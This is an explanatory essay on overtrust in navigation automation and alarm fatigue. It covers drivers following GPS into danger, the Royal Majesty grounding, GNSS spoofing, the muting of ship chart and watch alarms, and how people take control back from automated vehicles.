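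Other drivers had little chance of seeing the mistake. One man in the sample was driving at night when his device told him to turn right where a motorway ramp ran immediately beside a railway. He turned onto the tracks and followed them for 10 km, then jumped out before a train destroyed his car. In three of the sample's cases, all in the evening, people drove along a railway parallel to a road. Lin and colleagues suspect that map matching contributed. The program probably shifted each car's position from the railway to the road next to it, so the screen showed the driver in the right place.

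A more recent railway case is harder to interpret. On 2 June 2026, a 70-year-old woman drove along Seattle's light-rail tracks and up to an elevated station. According to Seattle Transit Blog's *Driver Blocks Trains on Elevated Tracks at Mount Baker Station* (2026), witnesses saw her enter at a street-level crossing. The track there is flush with the concrete for about the first 80 metres, so a car can drive on it. After that, the rails stand on raised blocks with a deep gap between them. She drove another 370 metres over these, and one witness heard loud screeching.

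The woman told police that she had been following her GPS. Carscoops' *Mazda Driver Followed Her GPS Onto Train Tracks* (2026) doesn't identify the navigation system. Officers found her extremely confused and unusually slow to answer questions, though apparently not drunk. A bad instruction could explain the turn onto the concrete, but it doesn't explain why she kept going over the raised rails. Her confusion may explain that better than her trust in a device.

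Turning back can also become less attractive the further a driver goes. Suppose a good road to a town takes 60 minutes, a dirt track takes 30, and the driver considers getting stuck as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. At the fork, the track saves 30 minutes, so it is worth taking if the chance of getting stuck is below 3%. Twenty minutes along the track, the surface is getting worse. Going on will take 10 minutes, while going back to take the road will take 80. Continuing now saves 70 minutes, so it is worth accepting a risk of up to 7%. The driver can therefore reason correctly at every point and still end up on a track she would not have chosen at the start.

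Several of the strandings Lin and colleagues collected follow this pattern. A British couple and their children spent four days stuck on an unsealed Australian road after heavy rain, having taken what they thought was a useful shortcut suggested by the device. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada and were stranded for 49 days, during which the husband died. The problem is acute for a lorry driver. By the time he can read the height on a bridge sign, he may have traffic behind him and nowhere to turn, so stopping means reversing an articulated vehicle down a lane.

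Delivery drivers work in unfamiliar places every day, and their employers may expect them to keep to the planned route. One driver, trying to reach Foulness Island one evening, drove an Amazon van onto the Broomway, a path across tidal mudflats in Essex, and had to abandon it. The coastguard gave this account and attributed the mistake to a GPS route, according to The Independent's *Amazon delivery driver follows sat nav onto ‘deadliest footpath in Britain’*. Kolirin, in *Amazon delivery van gets stuck after following GPS onto ‘dangerous’ mudflats*, describes the Broomway as a six-mile path, about 600 years old, that is not intended for vehicles.

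The island belongs to the Ministry of Defence. If a map marked its ordinary road as private and the Broomway as a public route, a program that avoided private roads could well choose the mudflats. That is a guess, but it shows how a sensible rule and a missing attribute can together produce a dangerous route. The Essex driver was not the first to follow GPS onto an unsuitable route. The Drive's *Amazon Delivery Van Gets Extremely Stuck Following GPS* (2020) describes a van far along a Californian trail meant for four-wheel-drive vehicles.

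### Following a robot that has just made a mistake

Researchers can't separate trust from the other explanations using accident reports, but they can try to with an experiment. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room and circled there before finding the right one. A few minutes later, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot was waiting outside the room, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building instead of the door the participant had come in through.

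All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it make mistakes. The researchers had expected those mistakes to deter people from following it. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants did not leave the way they had come in.

Participants may have trusted the experimenters more than the robot. They had volunteered for a study in a university building and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Some may have thought the study required them to follow the robot. This is a serious objection to applying the result to drivers, because no experimenter protects a driver who follows a bad route. Still, people may similarly trust a navigation app because they assume a large company has checked its maps.

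The main result is also weaker evidence about visible errors than it seems. An unfamiliar back exit might be perfectly good, and it might be closer. Only the dark room looked plainly wrong, and the researchers tested that on just a handful of people. The result doesn't prove that the robot's earlier mistakes had no effect, either. All 13 people who had seen it fail still followed it, but the true rate of refusal in such a group could be as high as one in five.

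Urgency seems to have mattered. In other experiments without the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Computerworld (2016). The presence of other people matters too. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) refers to earlier simulation experiments in which people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. People in a hurry may follow any clear direction, and a person alone with a robot has only the robot to follow. A motorist looking for an exit in heavy traffic is under similar time pressure, but an officer on a ship in open water has plenty of time to think. One of the robot researchers, quoted in Georgia Tech's announcement, said, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

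### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs how a well-equipped ship went so far off course in clear weather.

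About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate didn't account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a display about the size of a playing card. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

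The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, still labeled as coming from a GPS device. It marked the data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not read that mark. The autopilot's designers had assumed that a GPS receiver would only send positions from satellites. So the autopilot used increasingly inaccurate positions to steer along the planned track, while wind and sea carried the ship west-southwest at about half a knot. The ship's path differed from the plan by less than two degrees, too little to notice on the compass.

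The autopilot compared its own dead-reckoning position with the receiver's and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log. After ten hours, both positions were about five miles out in the same direction, so the difference between them was close to zero.

The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the autopilot's screen. The chart, the screen and the alarm's silence all depended on the same faulty position, but to an officer they must have looked like separate evidence that the ship was on course.

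The crew could have caught the error by checking the GPS against the bridge's Loran-C receiver, which used radio transmitters on land. The receiver gave the ship's correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. By then the ship must have been well over ten miles off its track, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been making deliberate comparisons. The crew may have assumed that the GPS signal was fine because the radar map was steady and no alarm sounded. When the signal had failed on earlier voyages, the map had jumped about and the position alarm had usually sounded.

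As the ship neared land, the officers received several more clues.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target appears where the buoy marking the start of the Boston traffic lanes should be | The chief officer takes it for the buoy, though glare from the sun stops him from seeing it |
| After 20:00 | The next buoy does not appear | The second officer tells the master he has seen it |
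| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports and takes no action |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and holds his course |
| 22:20 | The ship veers and heels over | The second officer switches to manual steering |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | The master has the instruments checked and discovers the GPS error |

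The radar target was probably a different buoy some 15 miles away. By bad luck, it appeared at the expected time, distance and bearing, which confirmed what the chief officer already believed. The missing buoy was a much stronger clue, but the second officer explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked the buoy up. The master had asked the right question, but the false answer removed his best chance of discovering the error.

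Someone can have a reasonable explanation for each clue and still be wrong to dismiss them all, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the officer thinks the GPS is miles off on only one voyage in 10,000. If the ship is on track, the radar misses a buoy one time in 20, unexpected red lights appear one time in 100, and harmless water looks white and broken one time in 50. If the ship is far off track, all three are certain to happen. No clue alone raises the chance of a GPS error above about 1%, so he can reasonably prefer the innocent explanation each time. But if the innocent explanations are independent of one another, the clues' effects on the odds multiply. After the missing buoy and the red lights, the chance of a GPS error is about one in six. After the white water, the odds are ten to one that the GPS is wrong.

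He didn't need to be nearly that sure to check. Looking at the Loran-C would have taken seconds, and so would widening the radar's range from six miles to twelve, which would have shown Nantucket. The Royal Majesty differs from most of the road cases because visibility was at least ten miles, the officers had evidence in front of them, and checking was easy. The second officer was new to the ship, but he had been through these traffic lanes before and had seen the buoys. Trust in the display is therefore a much better explanation here than for a stranger on a dark road.

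In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' overreliance on automation and the second officer's failure to act on the clues, as well as the company's inadequate training and defects in the design of the bridge system. Someone had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero, so it stayed silent in shallow water when it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

### Deliberate interference with satellite navigation

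The Royal Majesty lost its signal because of a loose cable, but ships now also lose theirs because someone interferes with GPS and the other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Jamming drowns the satellites' faint signals in radio noise, so a receiver usually loses its position and can report the loss. Spoofing replaces the signals with imitations, so the receiver calculates a false position and reports it as valid. News reports often call both jamming.

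On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea while sailing from Sudan. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, reported a commercial ship-tracking firm's conclusion that false signals had misled the crew. "Confirms" is too strong for the evidence. The firm analysed broadcasts from the ship's automatic identification system (AIS), which transmits the position that the ship's receiver calculates. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* more cautiously describes the interference as suspected. These are outside analysts' readings of tracking data, and an official investigation would also examine the ship's instruments and question the crew.

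The data do make interference likely. Before the grounding, the ship's reported position jumped about and at one point lay some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The day before, a British office that relays security information to merchant ships had passed on several reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea lasting for hours, according to India Seatrade News. The jump shows that the crew had lost the use of their satellite receiver, at least for a time, but not that they believed it, since no officer would steer by a position that far inland. They may have distrusted it completely and still run aground because they were close to shoals and had too little time to find their position another way.

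Larger jumps have become common. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* cites figures from Windward, a maritime data firm, showing that the average jump in affected ships' reported positions grew from 600 km in late 2024 to 6,300 km in early 2025. It listed interference from the Baltic to the coast of China. By July 2025 the Norwegian insurer Gard was urging shipping companies to prepare their crews and upgrade their equipment, according to VesselTracker (2025).

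Windward treats the growing distance as an escalation, and it may well reflect stronger interference. But the officer on watch can catch an error of 6,300 km more easily than one of 300 metres. A small error can put a ship on a reef while the chart display shows it in the middle of the channel. If the autopilot and the AIS take their position from the same receiver, they will agree with the display, as the instruments on the Royal Majesty did. Radar ranges to the shore, depth soundings and a look out of the window don't depend on satellites, so they can reveal the error if someone compares them with the chart.

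## Why do crews silence the alarms meant to protect them?

The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted their position partly because no alarm had sounded. Investigators of later groundings have often found that someone had muted the relevant alarm or switched it off. Silencing an alarm is easier to understand on a bridge or in an engine control room where alarms sound dozens of times an hour and few need action, even if it looks reckless after an accident. After enough such alarms, people respond more slowly or less fully, a change known as alarm fatigue.

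### Why most alarms are false

Most alarms sound when a reading crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alarms.

False alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the alarm is accurate. Suppose a system checks the water ahead 100,000 times, and one check in 1,000 involves a real hazard. The alarm sounds for 95% of the hazards and for 5% of the harmless cases.

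| | Alarm sounds | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazard | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No hazard | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

The system is right in 95% of cases, but only about one alarm in 54 is real because harmless cases outnumber hazards by 999 to one. Even a small error rate among the harmless cases produces many false alarms.

Moving the alarm threshold doesn't help much. If the readings follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a threshold that makes half the alarms real would miss half the hazards, while one that catches 99% of the hazards would make only about one alarm in 170 real. Only a better sensor or better information about the situation could reduce both false alarms and missed hazards.

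Many alarms on ships are accurate but unnecessary. The ship has left its planned corridor, or the tank is low, but the crew already knows or doesn't need to do anything. Engineers call these nuisance alarms. Like false alarms, they condition people to ignore the sound.

The number of alarms also tends to grow. Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) observe in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* that the industry has sometimes responded to an accident by adding another alarm. Each addition may be sensible on its own, but nobody is responsible for the total. A manufacturer also has more to fear from an alarm that fails to sound than from one that sounds needlessly, because the crew has to deal with the needless one.

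### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds; for example, an officer hears the depth alarm and checks the chart. Reliance means relaxing when it is silent; for example, she watches the traffic because she expects the alarm to warn her of shallow water. False alarms mainly discourage compliance, while missed hazards mainly discourage reliance.

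Reliance and compliance are not fully separate. In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, people monitored a system with an aid that either raised many false alarms or missed many faults. The misses mostly affected reliance, but the false alarms reduced both.

Relying on an alarm is reasonable when it works. In the example above, the chance of a hazard is one in 1,000 before the check, but only about one in 19,000 if the alarm stays silent. If a colleague has switched the alarm off, the chance is still one in 1,000 despite the silence. An officer who doesn't know the alarm is off will underestimate the danger by a factor of 19. She might have been safer with no alarm at all, because she would have known to check for hazards herself.

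In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined the results of 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time than with no aid at all. This is a useful warning against poor aids, but 70% is an unreliable threshold for design. In the example above, an alarm that never sounds would be right 99.9% of the time but useless. The break-even point also depends on how well people do without help, because an aid that improves a beginner's performance may only distract an expert.

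False alarms may not always make people ignore real ones. In a 2009 field study, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more of the real ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded.

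They could do this because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. A ship's officer in a busy strait can likewise see the buoys and the other ships, but an officer alone at night is less likely to notice a charted rock without the alarm. People also have much more reason to respond when half the alarms they hear are real than when only one in 54 is.

### How chart alarms work

Many ships navigate mainly by an Electronic Chart Display and Information System (ECDIS), which plots the ship's position continuously on a computer chart and can warn of shallow water ahead. To use this warning, an officer first enters a safety contour, the depth line that separates safe water from unsafe. ADMIRALTY (2026), the UK Hydrographic Office's chart brand, advises basing it on the ship's draught, the clearance needed under the keel, the quality of the chart data and the expected conditions. The look-ahead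 function projects the ship's path, and an alarm sounds if the path crosses the contour.

The look-ahead time involves the same trade-off as any other threshold. At 12 knots, a six-minute look-ahead reaches 1.2 nautical miles, which gives good warning in open water. In a winding channel, it would cross the bank and set off the alarm at almost every bend, even though the officer was about to turn. Cutting it to one minute would stop most of these alarms but reduce the reach to 0.2 nautical miles, and the cargo ship in the opening example needed 0.3 to turn clear of the shoal.

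Another problem with the safety contour is that the system can use only the depth lines on the chart. Suppose a ship draws 9 metres and its officer wants at least 11 metres of water, but the chart has lines only at 5, 10 and 20 metres. The system will use the next deeper line, 20 metres, and sound the alarm in a channel 15 metres deep, even though the ship has 6 metres of water under its keel. If the officer enters 10 metres instead, the alarm will stop, but the system will then treat water that leaves only one metre of clearance as safe.

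IMO's standards require four other ECDIS alarms, which ADMIRALTY lists as leaving the planned route, approaching a critical point such as a turn, losing the position signal, and using a chart whose coordinate system differs from that of the positioning system. Such a mismatch can make the ship appear hundreds of metres from its true position. An officer who has learned to dismiss route alarms by reflex could easily dismiss the mismatch alarm too, especially if the two sound similar. ADMIRALTY cites an assessment by the insurer NorthStandard in which half of crew members struggled to distinguish high-priority alarms from general alerts.

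### What investigators found on 31 ships

The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board and the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) had repeatedly found that crews made poor use of ECDIS, the electronic chart system, before groundings. To find out whether other crews used it in the same way, they interviewed 155 users and observed voyages on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018 for *Application and usability of ECDIS* (2021). MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* reports that the many false alarms eroded confidence, and that most operators disabled alarms or ignored alerts.

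Better settings would not have prevented all these alarms. DMAIB reports that some charted dangers triggered an alarm whatever the settings, and that the available depth lines often made it impossible to set a meaningful safety contour. Hazards were sometimes close by, as they always are in a harbour approach. Users might have been able to avoid other alarms, but complicated menus, gaps in their knowledge and fixed company settings hindered them. Some officers were afraid to change a setting in case they couldn't restore it.

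Crews coped with the alarms in two ways. Some stopped the sound by leaving alarm limits unset, muting the alarm or, where the software did not allow muting, physically disabling the sounder. Others left the sound on but accepted each alarm without finding out what had caused it. Both approaches reduced the distraction but left the crew little chance of noticing an important alarm.

The alarms sounded most often during pilotage, when a local pilot helps guide the ship through confined water. The crew is then looking out of the windows and watching buoys, so the chart is mainly a check, and muting its alarms may do little harm. In coastal and open water at night, a single officer may not look at the chart for some time, and alarms are rarer and more likely to be useful. The investigators found it "difficult to understand" why crews disabled the alarms in these conditions.

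One likely explanation is that crews mute an alarm in harbour, then forget or hesitate to restore it. The Royal Majesty crossed open water with its depth alarm still at the harbour setting. An officer who fears losing his current settings would also be slow to change them after every departure. The interviews support hesitation as a reason, though the study did not measure how often it kept alarms off at sea.

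The study lists 15 groundings since 2008 in which the setup or use of ECDIS played a part. In seven, the audible alarm was disabled, muted or not working. In an eighth, it was either not set or did not activate. The proportion is high partly because the investigators chose accidents involving ECDIS. The list also leaves out ships that muted the same alarms and arrived safely, so it can't show how much muting raises the risk of grounding.

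One of the seven was the CSL Thames, which grounded in the Sound of Mull in Scotland in 2011. The officer on watch had altered course to avoid another ship and did not notice that the new course led towards a shoal. A visual warning appeared on the chart, but he wasn't looking at it, and someone had disconnected the audible alarm. According to West P&I's *The use of ECDIS Alarms*, the ship's officers did not know the alarm should have sounded, so its silence gave them no reason to suspect a fault.

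Crews can also face too many warnings before the voyage starts. ECDIS can check a planned route automatically, but users told the investigators that important warnings were easy to miss among minor ones. In 2016, the second officer of the bulk carrier Muros changed a route so that it crossed Haisborough Sand, off the English coast. When he saved it, the system displayed many possible hazards. UK P&I Club's *ECDIS-related accidents and the human element* recounts that he closed the window without checking them. The audible alarm, which might have given him a second warning, was not working.

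The study is better evidence of why crews silence alarms than of how often they do it, because the investigators relied mainly on interviews and did not choose ships at random. It quotes a separate 2019 survey by Shipowners, a marine insurer, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them because of alarm fatigue. The share was 44% among masters and 60% among third officers. These are opinions about whether it happens, so they don't mean that crews silence 45% of alarms.

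After the early groundings, a 2017 revision of the chart display standard narrowed the conditions that trigger an audible alarm. ADMIRALTY describes the result as a quieter bridge where audible alarms carry more weight. But the interviews took place in 2018, after the revision, and DMAIB concluded that it had reduced the number of alarms only "to some degree".

### Counting alarms in the engine room

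Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, has since counted alarms directly. Its *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships, covering just over 2,000 days of operation. The data come from the ships' integrated automation systems, which monitor engines, pumps, tanks and other machinery, so the headline numbers describe the engine control room, not the bridge.

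The logs also contain far more "events" than alarms that sounded. Forty million events over 2,000 days is 20,000 a day for each ship, but even the ship with the highest average had about 2,600 alarms a day. Many alarms presumably have several log entries, such as when the alarm starts, when someone silences it and when the condition clears.

Cruise ships had the most alarms, averaging about 1,600 to 2,600 a day. One averaged 105 an hour, though its engineering officers guessed 22, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025). Ferries carrying vehicles and passengers generally had fewer. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the 11 ships met the recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour.

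The averages don't show sudden floods of alarms. The recommended maximum is ten alarms in any ten minutes, and no ship stayed below it. The table groups the ship-by-ship figures that Schliemann-Haug and colleagues published.

| Ship type | Number of ships | Most machinery alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise ships | 3 | 2,401 to 4,691 |
| Vehicle and passenger ferries | 4 | 54 to 408 |
| Vehicle cargo ship | 1 | 282 |
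| Tankers | 2 | 21 to 79 |
| Offshore support ship | 1 | 52 |

The highest figure is nearly eight alarms a second, too many for anyone to read, let alone investigate. When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power off Norway in 2019, about 1,000 alarms went off in the first ten seconds. Engineers on another ship told Schliemann-Haug and colleagues that they could acknowledge only one alarm at a time, so two of them had to stop other work to end the noise. When alarms come this fast, people silence them so that they can think. This differs from alarm fatigue, which develops over weeks or months of needless alarms, although Lloyd's Register groups the Viking Sky blackout with accidents to which alarm fatigue contributed.

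The limit of 30 alarms an hour comes from standards for industrial control rooms on land, where someone is always on duty. It is lenient for a ship whose engineers leave the engine room unattended and sleep at night, because a single alarm at 3 a.m. barely affects the hourly average but can wake an engineer who has to work the next day. On five such ships, at least one alarm sounded on about 63% of nights, counted from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with a range from 30% on an offshore support ship to 94% on a chemical tanker.

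Many of these alarms could be prevented without making the crew any less likely to hear about a real danger. On one cruise ship, the treatment plant for the spa pool set off 97,215 alarms in 2023. An engineer on a cruise ship said that spa alarms could arrive almost continuously for minutes, and that operators took turns muting them. Across the 11 ships, the ten most frequent alarms accounted for an average of 39% of the total. Faulty sensors and badly adjusted machinery, which can be repaired, caused many of them.

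Silencing an alarm is risky because, on some systems, an alarm that has been silenced but not acknowledged will not sound again if the fault returns. For example, if an engineer silences a bearing's temperature alarm without acknowledging it, the bearing could cool and then overheat again an hour later with no audible warning. *LR: Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Reduced* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that engineers told Lloyd's Register they commonly silenced alarms this way to stop them repeating.

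Crews judged fewer than 10% of the alarms worth acting on. When Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked 65 officers about their ten most typical alarms, the officers said 29% required action. Both figures can be right, because useless alarms may repeat far more often than useful ones. But both rely on the judgement of the people who silence the alarms, and someone who no longer investigates an alarm can't always know whether it mattered.

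It is unclear how well the results apply to other ships. The researchers chose ships with good safety records, so others may have worse alarm problems. But three of the 11 were cruise ships, which may have more alarms than other ships because they also carry kitchens, pools and hotel plumbing. None was a container ship or a bulk carrier, so the study provides little evidence about the ships that carry most of the world's cargo.

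### Counting alarms on the bridge

Researchers separately counted alarms in person on the bridges of two sister cruise ships. On a calm 16-hour trip from Menorca to Mallorca, they recorded 352 alarms, at least 126 of them from the ECDIS or the radar. They could not tell which of the two had caused another 50 because the officers acknowledged them so quickly. The engine control room received 728 alarms during the same trip.

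Bridge alarms averaged 22 an hour, which would meet the industrial limit, but the rate peaked at 56 an hour. On a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, it reached 74. If an officer took 20 seconds to investigate each alarm, 74 alarms would take almost 25 minutes of the hour. The officers at Gibraltar mostly looked out of the windows instead of investigating, in calm weather and lighter traffic than usual. They later guessed they had heard 50 to 70 alarms, but the researchers had counted 163.

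A captain of another very large cruise ship described the problem in a letter to the researchers. The ship averaged 196 navigation alarms a day, or about eight an hour, but during arrivals one sounded every 10 to 15 seconds. The company required the planned route to have a marked corridor all the way to the pier. The captain had to keep the corridor narrow to exclude any dangers, and the ship's predicted path kept touching its edge.

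Each alarm also sounded on 12 displays, slightly out of sync, and was so loud that the helmsman could not always hear orders. The captain had already reduced the alarms as far as seemed safe and feared that going further would compromise the ECDIS. The alarm was interfering with the navigation it was supposed to protect, and even a crew that followed every rule would have heard it.

Company settings may also have affected the number of alarms on the two sister ships. A second recording, on a similar route but with the captain's more relaxed settings, produced about a third as many alarms as the first. The ports and traffic also differed, so the settings can't account for the whole difference. The researchers did not test whether the quieter settings would have missed a hazard.

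### The alarm that checks whether the officer is awake

The Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS) checks whether the officer on watch is still responding, not whether there are rocks or other ships nearby. Under IMO's performance standard, the officer must reset it at a set interval of three to 12 minutes. If she doesn't, the warnings start on the bridge and then spread to other parts of the ship. With a 12-minute interval, the sequence is as follows:

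| Time since the last reset | Warning |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 15 seconds | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 12 minutes 30 seconds | An alarm sounds for the master or a backup officer elsewhere on the ship |
| 14 minutes | An alarm sounds for other crew members who can help |

Larger cargo ships may allow up to three minutes before the last stage, to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge. On some ships, the officer must press a button to reset the timer. On others, using the radar or moving in front of a sensor is enough. The automatic methods are less annoying, although a restless sleeper could conceivably trigger a motion sensor and reset the timer.

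Almost every prompt goes to an officer who is awake. On a seven-hour watch, a 12-minute interval means about 35 prompts, and a three-minute interval means 140. If officers fell asleep on one watch in 500, they would answer about 17,500 prompts at the 12-minute interval for every watch on which the system was needed. If the button is out of reach of the chair, the officer has to get up and walk to it each time. Getting up may help a tired officer stay awake, but it also gives him a reason to switch the system off, as does the risk of waking the master if he forgets to press the button.

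Under IMO's standard, only the master should have access to the controls that switch the BNWAS off or change its interval, but some crews keep the key or code on the bridge. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) lists this among the reasons crews could disable the system, along with older units that need a manual reset and a belief that the alarm is an unnecessary nuisance. Of the 81 collisions, groundings and similar accidents that MAIB had investigated since 2009, 20 involved a disabled BNWAS, an officer alone on watch in darkness or poor visibility, or both. MAIB did not say how many of the 20 involved a disabled alarm.

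In one of the more public failures, the container ship NCL Salten missed a turn in a Norwegian fjord on 22 May 2025, continued at 16 knots and ended up on the lawn of a house. The second officer admitted he had fallen asleep but said no alarm had sounded. An inspection found that the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) had been off before the grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). The inspectors also found that the ship's safety management system did not meet requirements.

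A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the accident might not have happened if the alarm had been on. That depends partly on the alarm's interval. On its longest setting, a BNWAS may take 12 and a half minutes to alert the master, and a ship at 16 knots covers about 3.3 nautical miles in that time. With a three-minute interval, the ship covers less than a mile before the master is alerted. The longest setting could therefore be too slow in a narrow fjord, unless the buzzer on the bridge woke the officer first.

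In October 2024, the cargo ship Kairit was sailing from Germany to England when its chief officer fell asleep in a chair on the bridge, shortly after sending the lookout to inspect the ship. Swedish and Danish traffic controllers noticed that the ship had missed a turn and called it repeatedly. When the master arrived for his watch at 06:50, the phone was ringing, radio alarms were sounding and the ship was heading for the Danish coast. He turned it away in time.

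The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) on the MV Kairit was off. The master couldn't remember whether he had switched it on after leaving port, and the chief officer couldn't remember its status when he took over at midnight. Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit thought the chief officer was probably in deep sleep, since the calls and alarms had not woken him (*MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters*, 2025). A BNWAS buzzer on the bridge might not have woken him either, but the later alarm in the master's cabin could have brought the master to the bridge sooner. Even with the longest interval, that alarm should have sounded by about six o'clock, some 50 minutes before he happened to arrive.

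### Crews, designers and managers

The chief officer of the Kairit had been awake from about 07:00 until 22:00, handling cargo and preparing for departure. He had at most two hours' rest before a seven-hour night watch. Only he and the master shared the bridge watches, and the ship's eight cabins were full. His recorded hours met the international rules on rest. MSIU attributed the lookout's absence more to pressures in the system than to "complacency", because somebody had to inspect the ship and few people were available.

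This is a good explanation for why he was alone and fell asleep, but not for why the BNWAS was off. A tired officer with no lookout especially needed it, and switching it on would not have required another crew member or another cabin. The master and chief officer could have checked it at midnight in a few seconds. MSIU found only that the crew did not seem concerned that it was off, a pattern MSIU had already seen in several other groundings.

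Crews therefore deserve more of the blame for a disabled BNWAS than for a muted chart alarm. MAIB also found that people had falsified logbooks and records of rest hours in some cases it reviewed, which awkward menus do not explain. But people often did this to avoid penalties for schedules that the crew could not keep honestly, so managers share the responsibility. They decide how many officers to employ and whether anyone checks that the alarm is on. After the near-grounding, the Kairit's operator added a third watchkeeping officer and made the BNWAS a compulsory item in its audits.

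Chart alarms are different because even a conscientious officer can't avoid many of them. Some sound whatever the settings, which is stronger evidence of a design fault than reports that officers of every rank silence alarms, since bad habits can be common too. An officer who investigated every alarm in a crowded strait would have less time to look out of the window, so a company that punished him for muting them would be asking him to navigate less safely. DMAIB argued that admonishing users is unlikely to work where the design itself produces the behaviour.

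It is still fair to expect the same officer to restore the alarms once the ship is at sea. A display that clearly showed which alarms were off would make this easier, as would a handover routine that included them. MAIB found that some ships' voyage data recorders did not record whether the BNWAS was on. On those ships, an officer who switches it off avoids dozens of interruptions a watch, and the owner may not find out until the ship has run aground.

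## Can a person take control in time, and does the override work?

After an officer hears an alarm and believes it, they still have to take control of the ship. Engineers call this transfer of control from automation to a person a takeover. A takeover involves the last two steps of the intervention chain, which are acting in time and having the action take effect. Most automated ships, cars and cranes let people overrule the software, but some overrides require much more knowledge than others.

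### Four kinds of override

In most cars, the driver can override the automation by steering or braking. She needs to know where the car should go, but not which mode it is in, because the movement that corrects the car also cancels the automation. On some cars, though, turning the wheel switches off the steering assistance but leaves the cruise control on, so the car holds its speed into a bend when she thought she had taken full control. If the software fails to register her input, she can usually still steer and brake, because most cars keep a mechanical link to the steering and a hydraulic one to the brakes.

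If a driver can always override a car's automation, the driver can also do so by mistake. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. That finding doesn't show whether the driver meant to do so.

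Ships more often have a mode switch, such as a button that changes from autopilot to hand steering. Until the officer presses it, the wheel or levers may do nothing, so she has to know which mode the ship is in. If she gets this wrong, the steering will seem broken when it is working. If the switch fails, she needs another way to steer, and on many ships the crew can move the rudder from the steering gear compartment.

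An emergency stop requires the least understanding of any override, because a worker who sees a crane doing something odd can hit the red button without knowing the cause. Designers commonly wire the button so that a broken connection also stops the machine, and the fault then causes a delay instead of disabling the override. But stopping isn't always safe, as with the ship near a shoal. Even for cranes, machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and braking under control before cutting it, because an abrupt stop can leave the load swinging.

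In the fourth design, the vehicle signals the person to take over and stops by itself if nobody does. Under United Nations rules for cars that keep their lane automatically, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop, and the car should then brake fairly gently. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rules allow, it would cover about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 or so while braking. The automatic stop protects a driver who has fallen asleep, though the car may stop in a live traffic lane. The design depends on the car detecting its own failure. If it doesn't, it neither alerts the driver nor stops, and a driver who was allowed to look away has no reason to look up.

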